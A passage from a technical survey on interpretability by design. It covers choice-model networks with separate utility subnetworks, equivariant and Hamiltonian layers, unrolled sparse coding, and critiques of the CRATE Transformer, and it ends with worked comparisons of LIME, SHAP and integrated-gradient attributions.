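where V depends on things the researcher has measured, such as price, travel time and income, and ε covers everything else. The researcher does not know ε and treats it as random noise.

One choice of noise leads to a formula that most classification networks already contain. Suppose that the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below ε is exp(−e^−ε). For a given value ε of the noise in option k, a rival j loses if its own noise is below Vₖ − Vⱼ + ε. The chance of this is exp(−e^−ε × e^(Vⱼ − Vₖ)). Multiplying these chances for all rivals, and then by the density of the noise in option k, which is e^−ε × exp(−e^−ε), gives

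e^−ε × exp(−S × e^−ε), where S = Σⱼ e^(Vⱼ − Vₖ)

The sum S runs over all options, including k itself, which contributes 1. To get the overall probability, integrate over all values of ε. With t = e^−ε, the integral becomes that of e^(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Hence

Pₖ = 1/S = e^(Vₖ) / Σⱼ e^(Vⱼ)

The softmax, the usual last step of a classification network, turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The multinomial logit model in economics uses the same formula to turn the utilities of options into choice probabilities, so an economist can read the network's scores as utilities, even if nobody designed the network with economics in mind.

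In an ordinary fully connected network, the utility of the bus can depend on the price of petrol, the walking time and every other input. Standard choice models let each option's utility depend only on that option's own attributes and on the traveller. Wang and colleagues built this restriction into a network by giving each option its own subnetwork. The bus subnetwork receives the cost and duration of the bus journey and, after some layers, the traveller's income, education and similar traits, but not the cost of driving. The subnetworks' outputs are combined only at the softmax.

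The restriction removes most of the connections. Two fully connected layers of 600 units have 360,000 connections between them. Dividing both layers among five options, with 120 units each, leaves 5 × 120 × 120 = 72,000. For networks with ten layers of about 600 units, Wang and colleagues count roughly 3 million weights in the fully connected design and 0.5 million in theirs.

They compared the designs on two datasets. A 2017 survey from Singapore had 8,418 observations and five options: walking, public transport, driving, ride sharing and self-driving cars. A public dataset had 2,929 choices between two trains. They tried 50 random combinations of depth, width and training settings for each design. The table gives accuracy on test data. For comparison, it includes the multinomial logit, a standard choice model that applies the softmax to simple weighted sums.

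| Model | Singapore, best (%) | Singapore, top ten (%) | Trains, best (%) | Trains, top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subnetwork per option | 61.0 | 60.4 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| Fully connected | 58.7 | 57.6 | 72.1 | 70.7 |
| Multinomial logit | 51.2 | – | 67.9 | – |

Wang and colleagues summarise the advantage as 2–3% on both datasets. That fits the Singapore results, where adjusting the usual training settings never closed the gap. On the train data, it holds only for the weaker networks they plotted. The top ten differ by half a percentage point, or two or three choices in a test set of fewer than 500, and the best network was fully connected.

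### Two sources of error

Statistical learning theory explains why removing connections can help or hurt. Let f* be the true pattern of choices, f° the best approximation to it that a given architecture can express with any weights, and f̂ the network that training actually produces. If L is the expected error on new data, then

L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L(f°)] + [L(f°) − L(f*)]

The first bracket is the estimation error, which arises because training has only a limited sample for finding good weights. The second is the approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data because the architecture cannot express the true function. A fully connected network can express every function that a divided network of the same depth and width can, so its approximation error is never larger. Its estimation error is usually larger because training must select from more functions.

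Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the estimation error. With K options and D layers, dividing the network lowers this limit by a factor of K^(D/2). At ten layers, that factor is 3,125 for five options but only 32 for two. The error itself is unlikely to fall by that much, because these factors apply only to its upper limit. Still, as the limits suggest, the restriction helped clearly with five travel options and barely with two trains.

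The same trade-off may account for KBANN's results. The rules reduced the estimation error when examples were few, and this advantage faded as the training set grew. In the gene-cutting task, an imperfect theory could have become a disadvantage once the standard network had enough data to learn the task without it. A designer can therefore have good reason to build in a somewhat false assumption, especially when data are scarce.

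### The red bus and the blue bus

Wang and colleagues also argue that their network is easier to interpret because its substitution patterns, the ways travellers switch between options when one gets worse, are more regular. They measured these patterns with elasticities, the percentage change in a probability when a cost or travel time rises by 1%. When the cost of driving rose by 1%, their network raised the probability of every other option by 1.71% to 1.74%. In the fully connected network, the increases ranged from 0.90% for walking to 2.08% for ride sharing. That network also oddly predicted that a rise in bus fares would make people less likely to walk, and that once driving cost more than $15, further increases would sharply reduce the probability of taking the bus.

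The regular pattern follows from the design. Under the softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of walking and taking the bus is

P(walk) / P(bus) = e^(V(walk) − V(bus))

If the utilities of walking and taking the bus do not depend on the cost of driving, a rise in that cost cannot change this ratio, so walking and the bus must gain by the same percentage. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Wang and colleagues' network has this property regardless of what the survey respondents did, so finding it in the results is not evidence about how travellers behave.

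A standard example in economics shows how the property can fail. Suppose that half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. An identical blue bus also runs, but its fare is so high that nobody takes it. The blue bus company then lowers its fare to match the red bus. If commuters do not care about colour, the bus riders should split evenly between the two buses, leaving 50% of commuters in cars and 25% on each bus. But under the property, the ratio of drivers to red bus riders has to stay at one to one, and the two buses now have equal utilities, so the model predicts a third of commuters for each option. This would mean that a third of the drivers switch to a bus, even though the blue bus offers them nothing that the red bus did not.

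The mistake comes from treating the noise terms as independent. Someone who dislikes crowded red buses will dislike crowded blue ones too, so the unmeasured parts of the two utilities are correlated. More training does not help, because the network cannot use the blue fare to compute the other two utilities. A fully connected network could get the shares right by lowering the score of each bus by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when the fares match. But then the score for the red bus would depend on the blue bus, and would no longer be the utility of riding a red bus that its label suggests.

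The Singapore options include driving, ride sharing and self-driving cars, which may well resemble each other in ways the survey did not measure. The nested logit, economists' standard remedy, groups similar options and allows more switching within a group. It was 52.1% accurate on the Singapore test data, compared with 51.2% for the multinomial logit. This is weak evidence that the property does not hold exactly there, although both models were much less accurate than the networks.

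### Testing the theory by changing the design

Wang and colleagues reply that comparing the two architectures tests the assumption. Only the fully connected network allows for travellers who judge each option against the others. Economists have proposed such behaviour, for instance when people treat the average market price as a reference point. Since the divided network predicted better, Wang and colleagues conclude that people more likely judge each option by its own attributes.

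This is an advantage of deriving an architecture from theory, because a designer who finds a layout by trial and error learns little about travellers from its success. But the conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Wang and colleagues show that a restricted network can perform better even when its assumption is false, if the restriction reduces estimation error enough. A large reduction is plausible here, because only about 5,600 of the Singapore observations were available for training, far fewer than the 3 million weights of a large fully connected network. The train data can't test independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires at least three options, because travellers chose between only two. They can test whether the attributes of one train affect how people value the other, and on these data the designs performed about equally.

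A more informative test would be to increase the amount of data and see whether the gap closes or reverses. Another would be to simulate travellers whose way of choosing is known, as Wang and colleagues call for. They also leave open whether the irregular pattern in the fully connected network reflects real behaviour. For now, their comparison shows that the assumption is useful with a few thousand observations and five options, but not that it is true. Other researchers have used networks to discover new theories of human choice, and a later section discusses whether people learn anything from them.

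### What stays opaque inside each subnetwork

The inputs and single output of each subnetwork have a defined meaning. The layers between them are ordinary fully connected layers, with very roughly 100,000 weights per option in the larger networks. Their hidden units have no labels, and economics does not specify what they should compute. A reader can be sure that the cost of driving does not affect the utility of the bus, but cannot tell how the network combines bus fare, travel time and income.

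Many purposes don't require that knowledge. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2018), an earlier paper with the same main title, ignores the individual weights and treats the trained network as one function. Changing an input slightly and recording how the probabilities respond gives the elasticities. Dividing the response to travel time by the response to cost gives the value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. The paper obtained all the usual economic quantities this way from fully connected networks, so none of them requires a special architecture.

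The numbers can be unreliable, however. The 2018 paper found that they depend heavily on settings such as depth and width. As in the lamp example, repeated training can produce different functions that predict about equally well. The functions can also behave strangely in places, for example by making an option more attractive as its price rises. Averaging over many trained networks or many travellers makes the results more reliable but less informative about any one person.

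Dividing the network by option removes one kind of irregularity, but each subnetwork can still learn an unreasonable relationship between an option's attributes and its utility. For example, the architecture does not require an option's utility to fall as its cost rises. In Wang, Mo and Zhao's results, a 1% increase in walking time lowers the probability of walking by 1.9% in the multinomial logit, 4.2% in the fully connected networks and 10.0% in the divided ones. The assumption of separate utilities does not give a city planner a reason to prefer the last figure.

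## Deriving layers from symmetries, physical laws and algorithms

The economic theory behind the travel network determined which inputs reached which subnetwork, but the layers inside each subnetwork were ordinary. Other designers start from a symmetry of the problem, a physical law, or an algorithm that already solves part of the problem, and derive layer operations that are consistent with it.

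### Symmetry on a ring of four points

A symmetry is a change that should make no essential difference, such as moving a cat from one side of a photograph to the other. A layer f is equivariant to a set of transformations if

f(gx) = g f(x)

for every transformation g in the set and every input x. In other words, transforming the input and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then transforming its output. If the output does not change at all, so that f(gx) = f(x), the layer is invariant.

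Take four identical temperature sensors spaced evenly around a pipe, with readings x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A layer that turns them into four new numbers by weighted sums has 4 × 4 = 16 weights. Suppose that no position on the pipe is special. Then moving all the readings round by one place should move the output round by one place. Feed in a single pulse, (1, 0, 0, 0), and call the output (a, d, c, b). The output for (0, 1, 0, 0) then has to be (b, a, d, c), and the outputs for the other two pulses follow in the same way. Every set of readings is a weighted sum of the four pulses, so a, b, c and d determine the whole layer:

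y₀ = ax₀ + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₃
y₁ = dx₀ + ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃
y₂ = cx₀ + dx₁ + ax₂ + bx₃
y₃ = bx₀ + cx₁ + dx₂ + ax₃

The layer now has four free weights instead of sixteen, and every output uses the same four relative to its own position, as in a convolution. A designer may also assume that each output depends only on the sensor at that point and its two neighbours, which sets c to zero and leaves a three-point filter. This second assumption is a claim about how heat spreads along the pipe and does not follow from the symmetry.

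| What the layer must satisfy | Free weights |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Equivariance to shifts | 4 |
| Equivariance to shifts, neighbours only | 3 |
| Equivariance to every reordering of the points | 2 |

The same reasoning explains the convolutional layer in image networks. If opposite edges of a 32 × 32 image join up like the ends of the ring, equivariance to shifts cuts the weights of a fully connected layer from about a million to 1,024. Restricting each output to a 3 × 3 neighbourhood then leaves the nine weights of the usual filter. Stacking such layers preserves equivariance, because f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)). Replacing negative values with zero at each point also preserves it.

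### Rotations and reorderings

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended the idea to quarter turns and reflections. For quarter turns, the first layer applies each filter in four orientations, producing four maps. Rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates each map and also changes the order of the four maps cyclically. Later layers have to account for both changes. Connecting four maps to four maps with ordinary 3 × 3 filters takes 16 × 9 = 144 weights. The equivariant version needs only 36, because the filters that produce one map are rotated copies of those that produce another.

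A list of the atoms in a molecule has no natural order, so a network that reads it should be equivariant to reordering. The only weighted sums with this property have the form

yᵢ = axᵢ + b × (sum of the other entries)

with two weights however long the list is. Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*, turned such cases into a general recipe. The designer identifies the kind of object that the data live on, such as a grid, a set or a graph, and the symmetries of that object. Equivariant layers then do most of the work, and an invariant layer at the end supplies a single answer when the task calls for one. Convolutional networks and graph networks, which engineers had developed largely separately, come out of the same recipe with different symmetries.

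The designer still has to choose the right symmetry. A network that is invariant to half turns must give the same answer for a handwritten 6 and a handwritten 9, whatever its weights. Gambhir and colleagues give an example from physics. The Standard Model of particle physics can describe only data that respect the symmetries of special relativity. Data about the universe as a whole do not respect those symmetries globally, so cosmologists need a more adaptable model.

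An equivariant architecture allows people to predict one aspect of the network's behaviour without looking at a single weight. They know how the output changes when the input shifts or turns, including for inputs that nobody has tried. They don't know what the network looks for. On the pipe, the weights a = 2, b = −1, d = −1 respond to differences between a sensor and its neighbours, while three weights of ⅓ take an average, and both filters are equivariant. With three weights, anyone can see which of the two training has produced. But a convolutional layer with 256 channels going in and 256 coming out has 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, a channel being one of the maps that a layer passes on. Gambhir and colleagues rank convolutional networks among the barely interpretable models. People can inspect the learned filters, they write, but what they see tends to be qualitative and hard to relate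 to physical features. (Whether built-in symmetry still improves performance when data are plentiful is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

### Motion from a single energy function

A network that predicts how a mass moves on a spring would ordinarily take its position q and momentum p and output two numbers, the rates at which q and p are changing. In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski had the network output one number instead, H(q, p), which plays the part of the energy. Classical mechanics gives both rates from the slopes of the energy:

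dq/dt = ∂H/∂p
dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

If the mass and the spring stiffness both equal 1, the true energy is H = p²/2 + q²/2, so dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. When the spring is stretched by 1 and held still, q is 1 and p is 0. On release, the momentum starts to change at a rate of −1 because the spring pulls the mass back. Training adjusts the network's weights until the two slopes agree with the measured rates, without being given the energy.

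Whatever function the network learns, the motion conserves it. By the chain rule,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

An ordinary network has no such safeguard. Suppose it has learned the first rate perfectly but has a small error in the second, so that dp/dt = −q − 0.01p. The true energy then falls by 0.01p² per unit of time, which averages about 1% of the energy. After 100 units, or about 16 swings, only about 37% is left. Suppose instead that a Hamiltonian network makes an error of similar size and learns the energy as p²/2 + 1.01q²/2. Starting from a stretch of 1, the true energy moves between 0.5 and 0.505 during every swing. The energy error does not accumulate, apart from any that comes from simulating the motion in discrete steps.

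In experiments by Greydanus and colleagues, an ordinary network and a Hamiltonian network predicted the rates of change for a mass on a spring about equally well. When the researchers used the networks to simulate the motion over a longer time, the energy drifted in the ordinary network's simulation but stayed nearly constant in the Hamiltonian network's. The test error therefore did not reveal a difference that matters for simulation.

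Because H stays constant, the network also cannot reproduce some real behaviour, such as a pendulum slowed by friction, whatever its weights. Greydanus and colleagues' data included recordings of a real pendulum, for which exact conservation was only an approximation.

People gain more from a Hamiltonian network than from a symmetry-based one, because its output, H, has a physical meaning as well as a guaranteed property. Gambhir and colleagues point out that anyone can deduce closed orbits from the form of Newton's law of gravity, without knowing the strength of gravity or seeing any data. Conservation likewise follows from the form of a Hamiltonian network. But Newton's law has one constant with a known meaning, while H is computed by layers of hidden units with no known meaning. For a single spring, a scientist can plot H against q and p and recognise the bowl shape, but ten planets have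 60 positions and momenta between them, which is too many to plot. A later section discusses attempts to recover equations from trained networks. Even a perfect energy function would leave some questions open, since astronomers can simulate Newtonian gravity in full detail and still find it difficult to explain why galaxies have the shapes they do.

### Turning an algorithm into layers

Many algorithms repeat a step until the answer stops changing. If the step consists of weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear function, it looks like a layer, and a designer can build a network by writing out the repetitions as successive layers, which engineers call unrolling.

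The standard example is sparse coding, which describes a signal as a combination of a few building blocks from a long list, or dictionary. Let x be the signal, let the columns of a table D be the building blocks, and let z list how much of each block to use. The aim is to minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries of z)

The first term measures the part of the signal that the blocks fail to reproduce. The second penalises using many blocks. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

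z ← shrink(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

Here x − Dz is the part of the signal still unexplained, multiplying by Dᵀ compares that part with each block, and η is the step size. The shrink operation moves every entry towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. If the amounts can't be negative, the operation replaces each entry v with max(0, v − ηλ).

Suppose the dictionary holds two blocks, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the signal is (3, 4), which is five times the second block. With η = ½ and λ = 1, the first pass takes the inner product of the signal with each block, which gives 3 and 5, then halves these and subtracts ½ to get amounts of 1 and 2. The next two passes give (0.9, 2.7) and (0.64, 3.08). The first amount reaches exactly zero on the seventh pass. The second settles at 4 rather than 5, because above 4 the penalty rises faster than the error falls.

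Collecting terms turns the update into a familiar form:

z ← max(0, Wx + Sz − θ), where W = ηDᵀ, S = I − ηDᵀD and θ = ηλ

and I is the table that leaves z unchanged. In the example, the two entries of S that connect one block to the other are −0.3. The blocks overlap by 0.6, so each one reduces the other's amount to keep the network from counting the same part of the signal twice.

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, fixed the number of passes, made each pass a layer, and let training adjust W, S and θ. They wanted a few layers to come close to the answer that the original algorithm reaches only after many passes. Before training, every number in such a network has a known purpose. Afterwards, W and S need not come from the same dictionary, and an entry of −0.3 in S may no longer measure an overlap. If the network approximates the algorithm well, the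 entries of z still make up a sparse code, but the intermediate results are no longer guaranteed to match steps of the algorithm, so a reader has to check before interpreting them that way.

### A Transformer derived from compression

The designers in 2010 knew which algorithm they wanted their network to speed up. With Transformers, researchers have instead started from the layers that engineers already use and looked for an objective whose optimisation would produce them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes this as treating a network's layers as successive steps that optimise some latent objective.

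*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) proposed such an objective and built a network from it called CRATE. CRATE processes an image as a set of tokens, vectors that each start out representing one patch. Yu and colleagues contend that a good representation arranges the tokens along several low-dimensional subspaces (flat slices of the full space, like lines or planes in a room) and gives them as few non-zero entries as possible. This is domain theory only in a weak sense, because it is a hypothesis about data in general and contains no knowledge of specific objects such as cats or balloons.

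To make the idea precise, they use the coding rate, an estimate of how much information it takes to record the tokens to a given precision. For tokens Z it is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + cZZᵀ)

where c depends on the precision and on the number and length of the tokens. The formula adds up ½ log(1 + u) over the independent directions in which the tokens vary, where u measures how much they vary in that direction. If u is 3 in each of two directions, the rate is 1.39. If the same total of 6 lies in one direction, the rate is only 0.97, so tokens that keep to few directions are cheaper to record. CRATE's layers should increase

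R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

The first term is the rate for all the tokens together, and a high value keeps them from collapsing into one place. The second term, Rᶜ, adds up the rates after projecting the tokens onto each subspace, and a low value means the tokens are compact within each one. U stands for the directions that span the subspaces. The last term counts the non-zero entries.

Each layer takes two steps. The first should lower Rᶜ by gradient descent. The exact slope contains a matrix inverse, which Yu and colleagues replace with an approximation that compares the tokens with one another and converts the similarities into weights with a softmax. The result is

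new Z = (1 − s)Z + s × attention(Z)

where s is the size of the step. Each token moves part of the way towards a weighted average of tokens like it. This is close to the attention layer of a Transformer, except that one table per subspace, Uᵀ, does the work of the three separate tables (query, key and value) that an ordinary attention layer learns. The second step handles the other two terms with one pass of ISTA, using a learned dictionary, and takes the place of the feed-forward layer.

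CRATE works reasonably well but is less accurate than a standard vision Transformer of similar size. On ImageNet, a benchmark collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a version with 22.8 million weights classified 70.8% of the images correctly, against 72.4% for a standard vision Transformer with 22.1 million. Yu and colleagues describe CRATE's performance as close to that of heavily engineered Transformers. The gap is wider at other sizes. CRATE's largest version, with 77.6 million weights, reached 71.3%, slightly below a standard Transformer with 5.7 million.

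### Whether the trained layers compress

Yu and colleagues call the network "fully mathematically interpretable", and they tested whether its layers behave as derived. They ran 1,000 images through a trained network and measured the compression term after each attention step and the share of non-zero entries after each ISTA step. Both improved from layer to layer in most cases. Untrained networks did much worse, which suggests that the layers learn to optimize the objective during training. The plots show two of the objective's three terms separately, not the full objective.

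Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a flaw in the first step. The layer that Yu and colleagues actually built leaves out the factor (1 − s) and simply adds the attention output to the tokens. A case with two tokens shows the effect. Let both lie on a single line at positions 1 and 3, so that the coding rate is ½ log(1 + sum of squares), and suppose for simplicity that attention weights them equally, giving an average of 2. With a step of ½:

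| Step | New positions | Coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3 | 1.20 |
| Exact gradient descent | 0.95, 2.86 | 1.16 |
| Move halfway to the average | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.13 |
| Add half the average | 2, 4 | 1.52 |

The simplified step in the last row does not compress the tokens. Hu and colleagues trace the problem to an approximation of the logarithm. For small u, log(1 + u) is roughly u − u²/2, and the simplified step uses only the second term, −u²/2. This term falls as u grows, so a step that reduces it spreads the tokens out. In a test with 12 attention steps, random subspaces and no ISTA steps, the compression term rose at every step.

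Complete networks behaved better, at least before training. Hu and colleagues trained CRATE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and measured all three terms together, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. In networks with random starting weights, the measure fell almost steadily over the first nine of 12 layers and then rose. They suspect that the ISTA step does some of the compressing. As training went on, however, the measure rose at nearly every layer. They suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and discards information needed to tell the classes apart.

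This result does not directly contradict what Yu and colleagues reported. A measure can decline from one layer to the next while training raises its overall level, and the two teams measured different quantities on different images. Layers are also hard to compare because each has its own learned subspaces. Hu and colleagues' formula uses different subspaces after layer 5 than after layer 4, so a falling curve does not prove that any single layer reduced the quantity it started with. The evidence supports a loose tendency to compress across the early layers, but it does not justify reading each trained attention layer as a step of gradient descent on the stated objective.

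Accuracy doesn't follow faithfulness to the derivation either. Hu and colleagues compared four versions:

| Attention step | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual: adds the attention output, as above | 76.9 | 43.4 |
| Sign reversed, so that the step compresses | 81.5 | 55.1 |
| Output table transposed | 85.5 | 60.6 |
| Output table learned separately (CRATE as used) | 86.7 | 62.4 |

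Correcting the sign helped considerably, but transposing a table, a change with no basis in the objective, helped more. The best version was the one Yu and colleagues had used in practice, in which the output table is no longer tied to the subspaces. The objective still seems to have some use. Among the measures Hu and colleagues compared across their networks, it had the highest overall correlation with the gap between training and validation loss (0.445 on a scale from −1 to 1). Adding it to the training loss improved accuracy in all eight comparisons, though by only 0.03 to 1.13 percentage points.

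### Work in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have changed the derivation, the training or both. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) treats the tokens as noisy points near a set of subspaces and derives layers that contain only attention. It proves how well these layers remove noise when the subspaces are known. In practice, training has to find the subspaces, and the proof does not cover whether it finds the right ones.

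Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, state that trained networks of this kind, including CRATE, do not steadily reduce their objective from layer to layer. They give two reasons. Nothing guarantees that the learned weights satisfy the conditions under which the steps reduce the objective. Training also nests the optimisation problem that the layers are supposed to solve inside the problem of choosing the weights, and the architecture does not account for this nesting.

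Their remedy is to require during training that the average loss fall with each layer, to at most a fixed fraction of its value after the layer before. They applied this constraint to RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model, which had to decide whether film reviews were positive. Under ordinary training, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at the 19th. With the constraint, it fell smoothly, and the model kept more of its accuracy when the researchers added noise to its inputs. When removing noise from video, the constrained networks did better at unfamiliar noise levels in five of nine comparisons, about equally well in three and slightly worse in one.

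These experiments show that training can produce steady descent, but the descent is on the task loss, such as errors in classifying reviews, rather than on an objective used to derive the layers. If RoBERTa, an ordinary Transformer, can descend as smoothly as an unrolled design, a smooth curve is poor evidence that a derivation explains the layers. The experiments did not include CRATE, so they don't show whether its layers could be made to reduce the coding rate without losing accuracy.

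Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, split CRATE's objective between training and the layers. A training loss handles the first term by spreading the representations evenly in all directions, and the layers handle the other two. Their attention step keeps the shrinking factor that CRATE left out. They also removed the ISTA dictionary, which cut the number of weights by about a third. At the largest of three sizes, the new network classified 88.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 89.2% for CRATE under the same training. It beat the attention-only network of 2025 by 3.9 to 6.6 points at equal size.

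The last comparison is the best sign that the choice of derivation matters in practice, because two networks built from the same kind of parts performed quite differently. It shows that the derivation was a good source of designs, but accuracy does not measure whether each trained layer carries out its assigned step. Bai and colleagues also let training adjust the proportions in which a layer mixes its three components, starting from the derived values. In another test, they replaced the feed-forward layers of an ordinary vision Transformer with a simple max(0, ·) and trained the result with help from another network. It lost 66% of its weights and hardly any accuracy (93.7% against 93.6% at the larger size), so the saving in weights does not depend on having a derived architecture. The coding rate can also be used without one. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026),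 a textbook, includes it in the training loss for a standard vision Transformer to keep different images from receiving the same representation.

### What a derived layer leaves unsaid

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) distinguishes penalties on the weights, which discourage a network from learning certain things, from architecture, which can make learning them impossible. One of his examples is CRATE, whose layers he claims cannot memorise noise because the compression objective prevents it geometrically.

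The comparison to a fence fits derived layers whose properties hold for every setting of the weights, such as equivariance to shifts or the conservation of H in a Hamiltonian network. It fits CRATE less well, because CRATE's compression depends on an approximation and on what training does to the subspaces. Tests by Hu and colleagues suggest that this compression often does not occur as designed. They also trained 64 networks of the CRATE family until the loss on the training images was only 0.01, even though the best version misclassified about 13% of new images in their accuracy tests. They did not train the networks on random labels, which would test memorisation directly, but their results give little reason to believe that these layers cannot memorise.

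A derivation rules out some functions and leaves training to choose among the rest. Critics can accept these restrictions as correct and still object that they don't explain what the network learned, which is usually what people who call it a black box want to know. CRATE's mathematics supports this objection. Yu and colleagues note that rotating all the tokens and subspaces together leaves R(Z) and Rᶜ unchanged, so these two terms cannot give any single entry of a token a meaning. They added the sparsity term because it favours some rotations over others. But renumbering the entries leaves even the full objective unchanged, so the theory would describe the network the same way if an entry that responds to wheels swapped places with one that responds to fur.

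Defenders reply that the derivation was meant to explain the role of each layer, not what each channel represents. A longer CRATE paper with the same main title, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), argues that researchers can analyse the network and modify it one layer at a time because every operator has a stated purpose. CRATE's history partly supports this. Hu and colleagues could find the faulty step because they had a formula to compare it with, and reversing its sign raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost 12 points. Researchers cannot check an ordinary attention layer this way, because it has no stated purpose.

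That reply is convincing for layers but weak for channels. If CRATE classifies a photograph as a balloon, the derivation explains that tokens moved towards subspaces and became sparser, but not which subspaces relate to balloons. Finding that out requires studying the trained network, as with any other Transformer.

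## The case for explaining networks after training, and its limits

Researchers can use post-hoc methods to look for what a derivation like CRATE's leaves unexplained. Banks, hospitals and software companies already rely on networks that nobody designed to be readable, and the great advantage of post-hoc methods is that they let researchers explain these networks without rebuilding them. The methods also require no theory of the domain, which matters for photographs and ordinary language, where nobody has anything like the biologists' rules for promoters.

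A trained network may even have learned something that the theory lacks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can perform well on new data only by capturing regularities of the world, and that researchers can try to extract them. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Grandmasters who studied examples of these concepts then solved more positions of the same kind than before. An architecture copied from existing chess theory would have had labels only for concepts that players already knew.

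### One share for each input

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 to explain a single prediction by approximating the model near the input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or hiding patches of a picture, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and uses the coefficients of that sum as the explanation.

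Suppose a bank's model awards points for a steady job (x) and for savings (y), each either present (1) or absent (0). An applicant with neither gets 0 points, one with only a job gets 2, one with only savings gets 4, and one with both gets 10. The formula is

f(x, y) = 2x + 4y + 4xy

so having both brings 4 extra points. To explain the score of 10, LIME looks for the best weighted sum over the four combinations. If all of them count equally, the result is −1 + 4x + 6y, which misses every one of the four scores by exactly 1. If each change to the input halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 4.7 and 6.7. The answer therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses, and neither version has a term for the combination.

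Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. Suppose a model uses a person's job and savings to produce a score of 10. If the job comes first, it adds 2 points and the savings then add 8. If the savings come first, they add 4 and the job then adds 6. The job's share is (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and the savings' share is (8 + 4)/2 = 6, which together make up the score. With ten inputs there are 1,024 combinations to evaluate, so programs usually work from a sample. SHAP replaces absent inputs with values from a baseline such as the training data.

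A bank with the simpler formula 4x + 6y would get exactly the same explanation:

| Applicant | 2x + 4y + 4xy | 4x + 6y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Job only | 2 | 4 |
| Savings only | 4 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley shares for the last applicant | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |

The explanation doesn't show the 4 points for the combination separately, because the method gives half to each input. An applicant who reads it would expect to lose 6 points if the savings ran out, but would lose 8 under the actual formula.

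Someone who suspects that two inputs interact can compute the interaction directly as f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which is 4 here. But a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and larger groups may interact too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that explanations with one share per input cannot represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for explanations that assign shares to groups of inputs, which suggests that part of the problem is the form of the explanation rather than the network.

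Other methods use slopes. The plain gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input increases. Integrated gradients averages that rate along a straight path from a baseline to the input point, then multiplies the average by the change in that input. For example, if the slope for x is 2 + 4y, it is 6 at the point (1, 1) but averages 4 along the path from (0, 0).

| Method, applied to the score of 10 | Job | Savings |
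|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 8 |
| LIME, with nearer copies counting more | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Shapley | 4 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 8 |

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that, in real models, popular methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input raised or lowered the output. Data scientists told the researchers that they had no principled way to settle such conflicts and used rules of thumb instead. In the bank's case, none of the methods has made a mistake. The figures 6 and 8 are correct for how much the score falls when one input is removed, but they add up to 14, so they cannot be shares of a score of 10. The figures 4 and 6 are proper shares but give the wrong falls in score. People go wrong when they treat the first pair as shares or the second as the effects of removing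 an input.

### Attributions and "what if" questions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes that misuse as common. It cites a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The paper's main theorem implies that such values do not justify this conclusion, although the conclusion might still be true.

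The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if each input gets the share it would get on its own when the inputs do not interact.

A case with one input shows why these properties cause trouble. Measure income on a scale where the applicant stands at 0, and let the baseline consist of two other people, at −1 and 1. Completeness alone then fixes the attribution:

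attribution = f(0) − ½ [f(−1) + f(1)]

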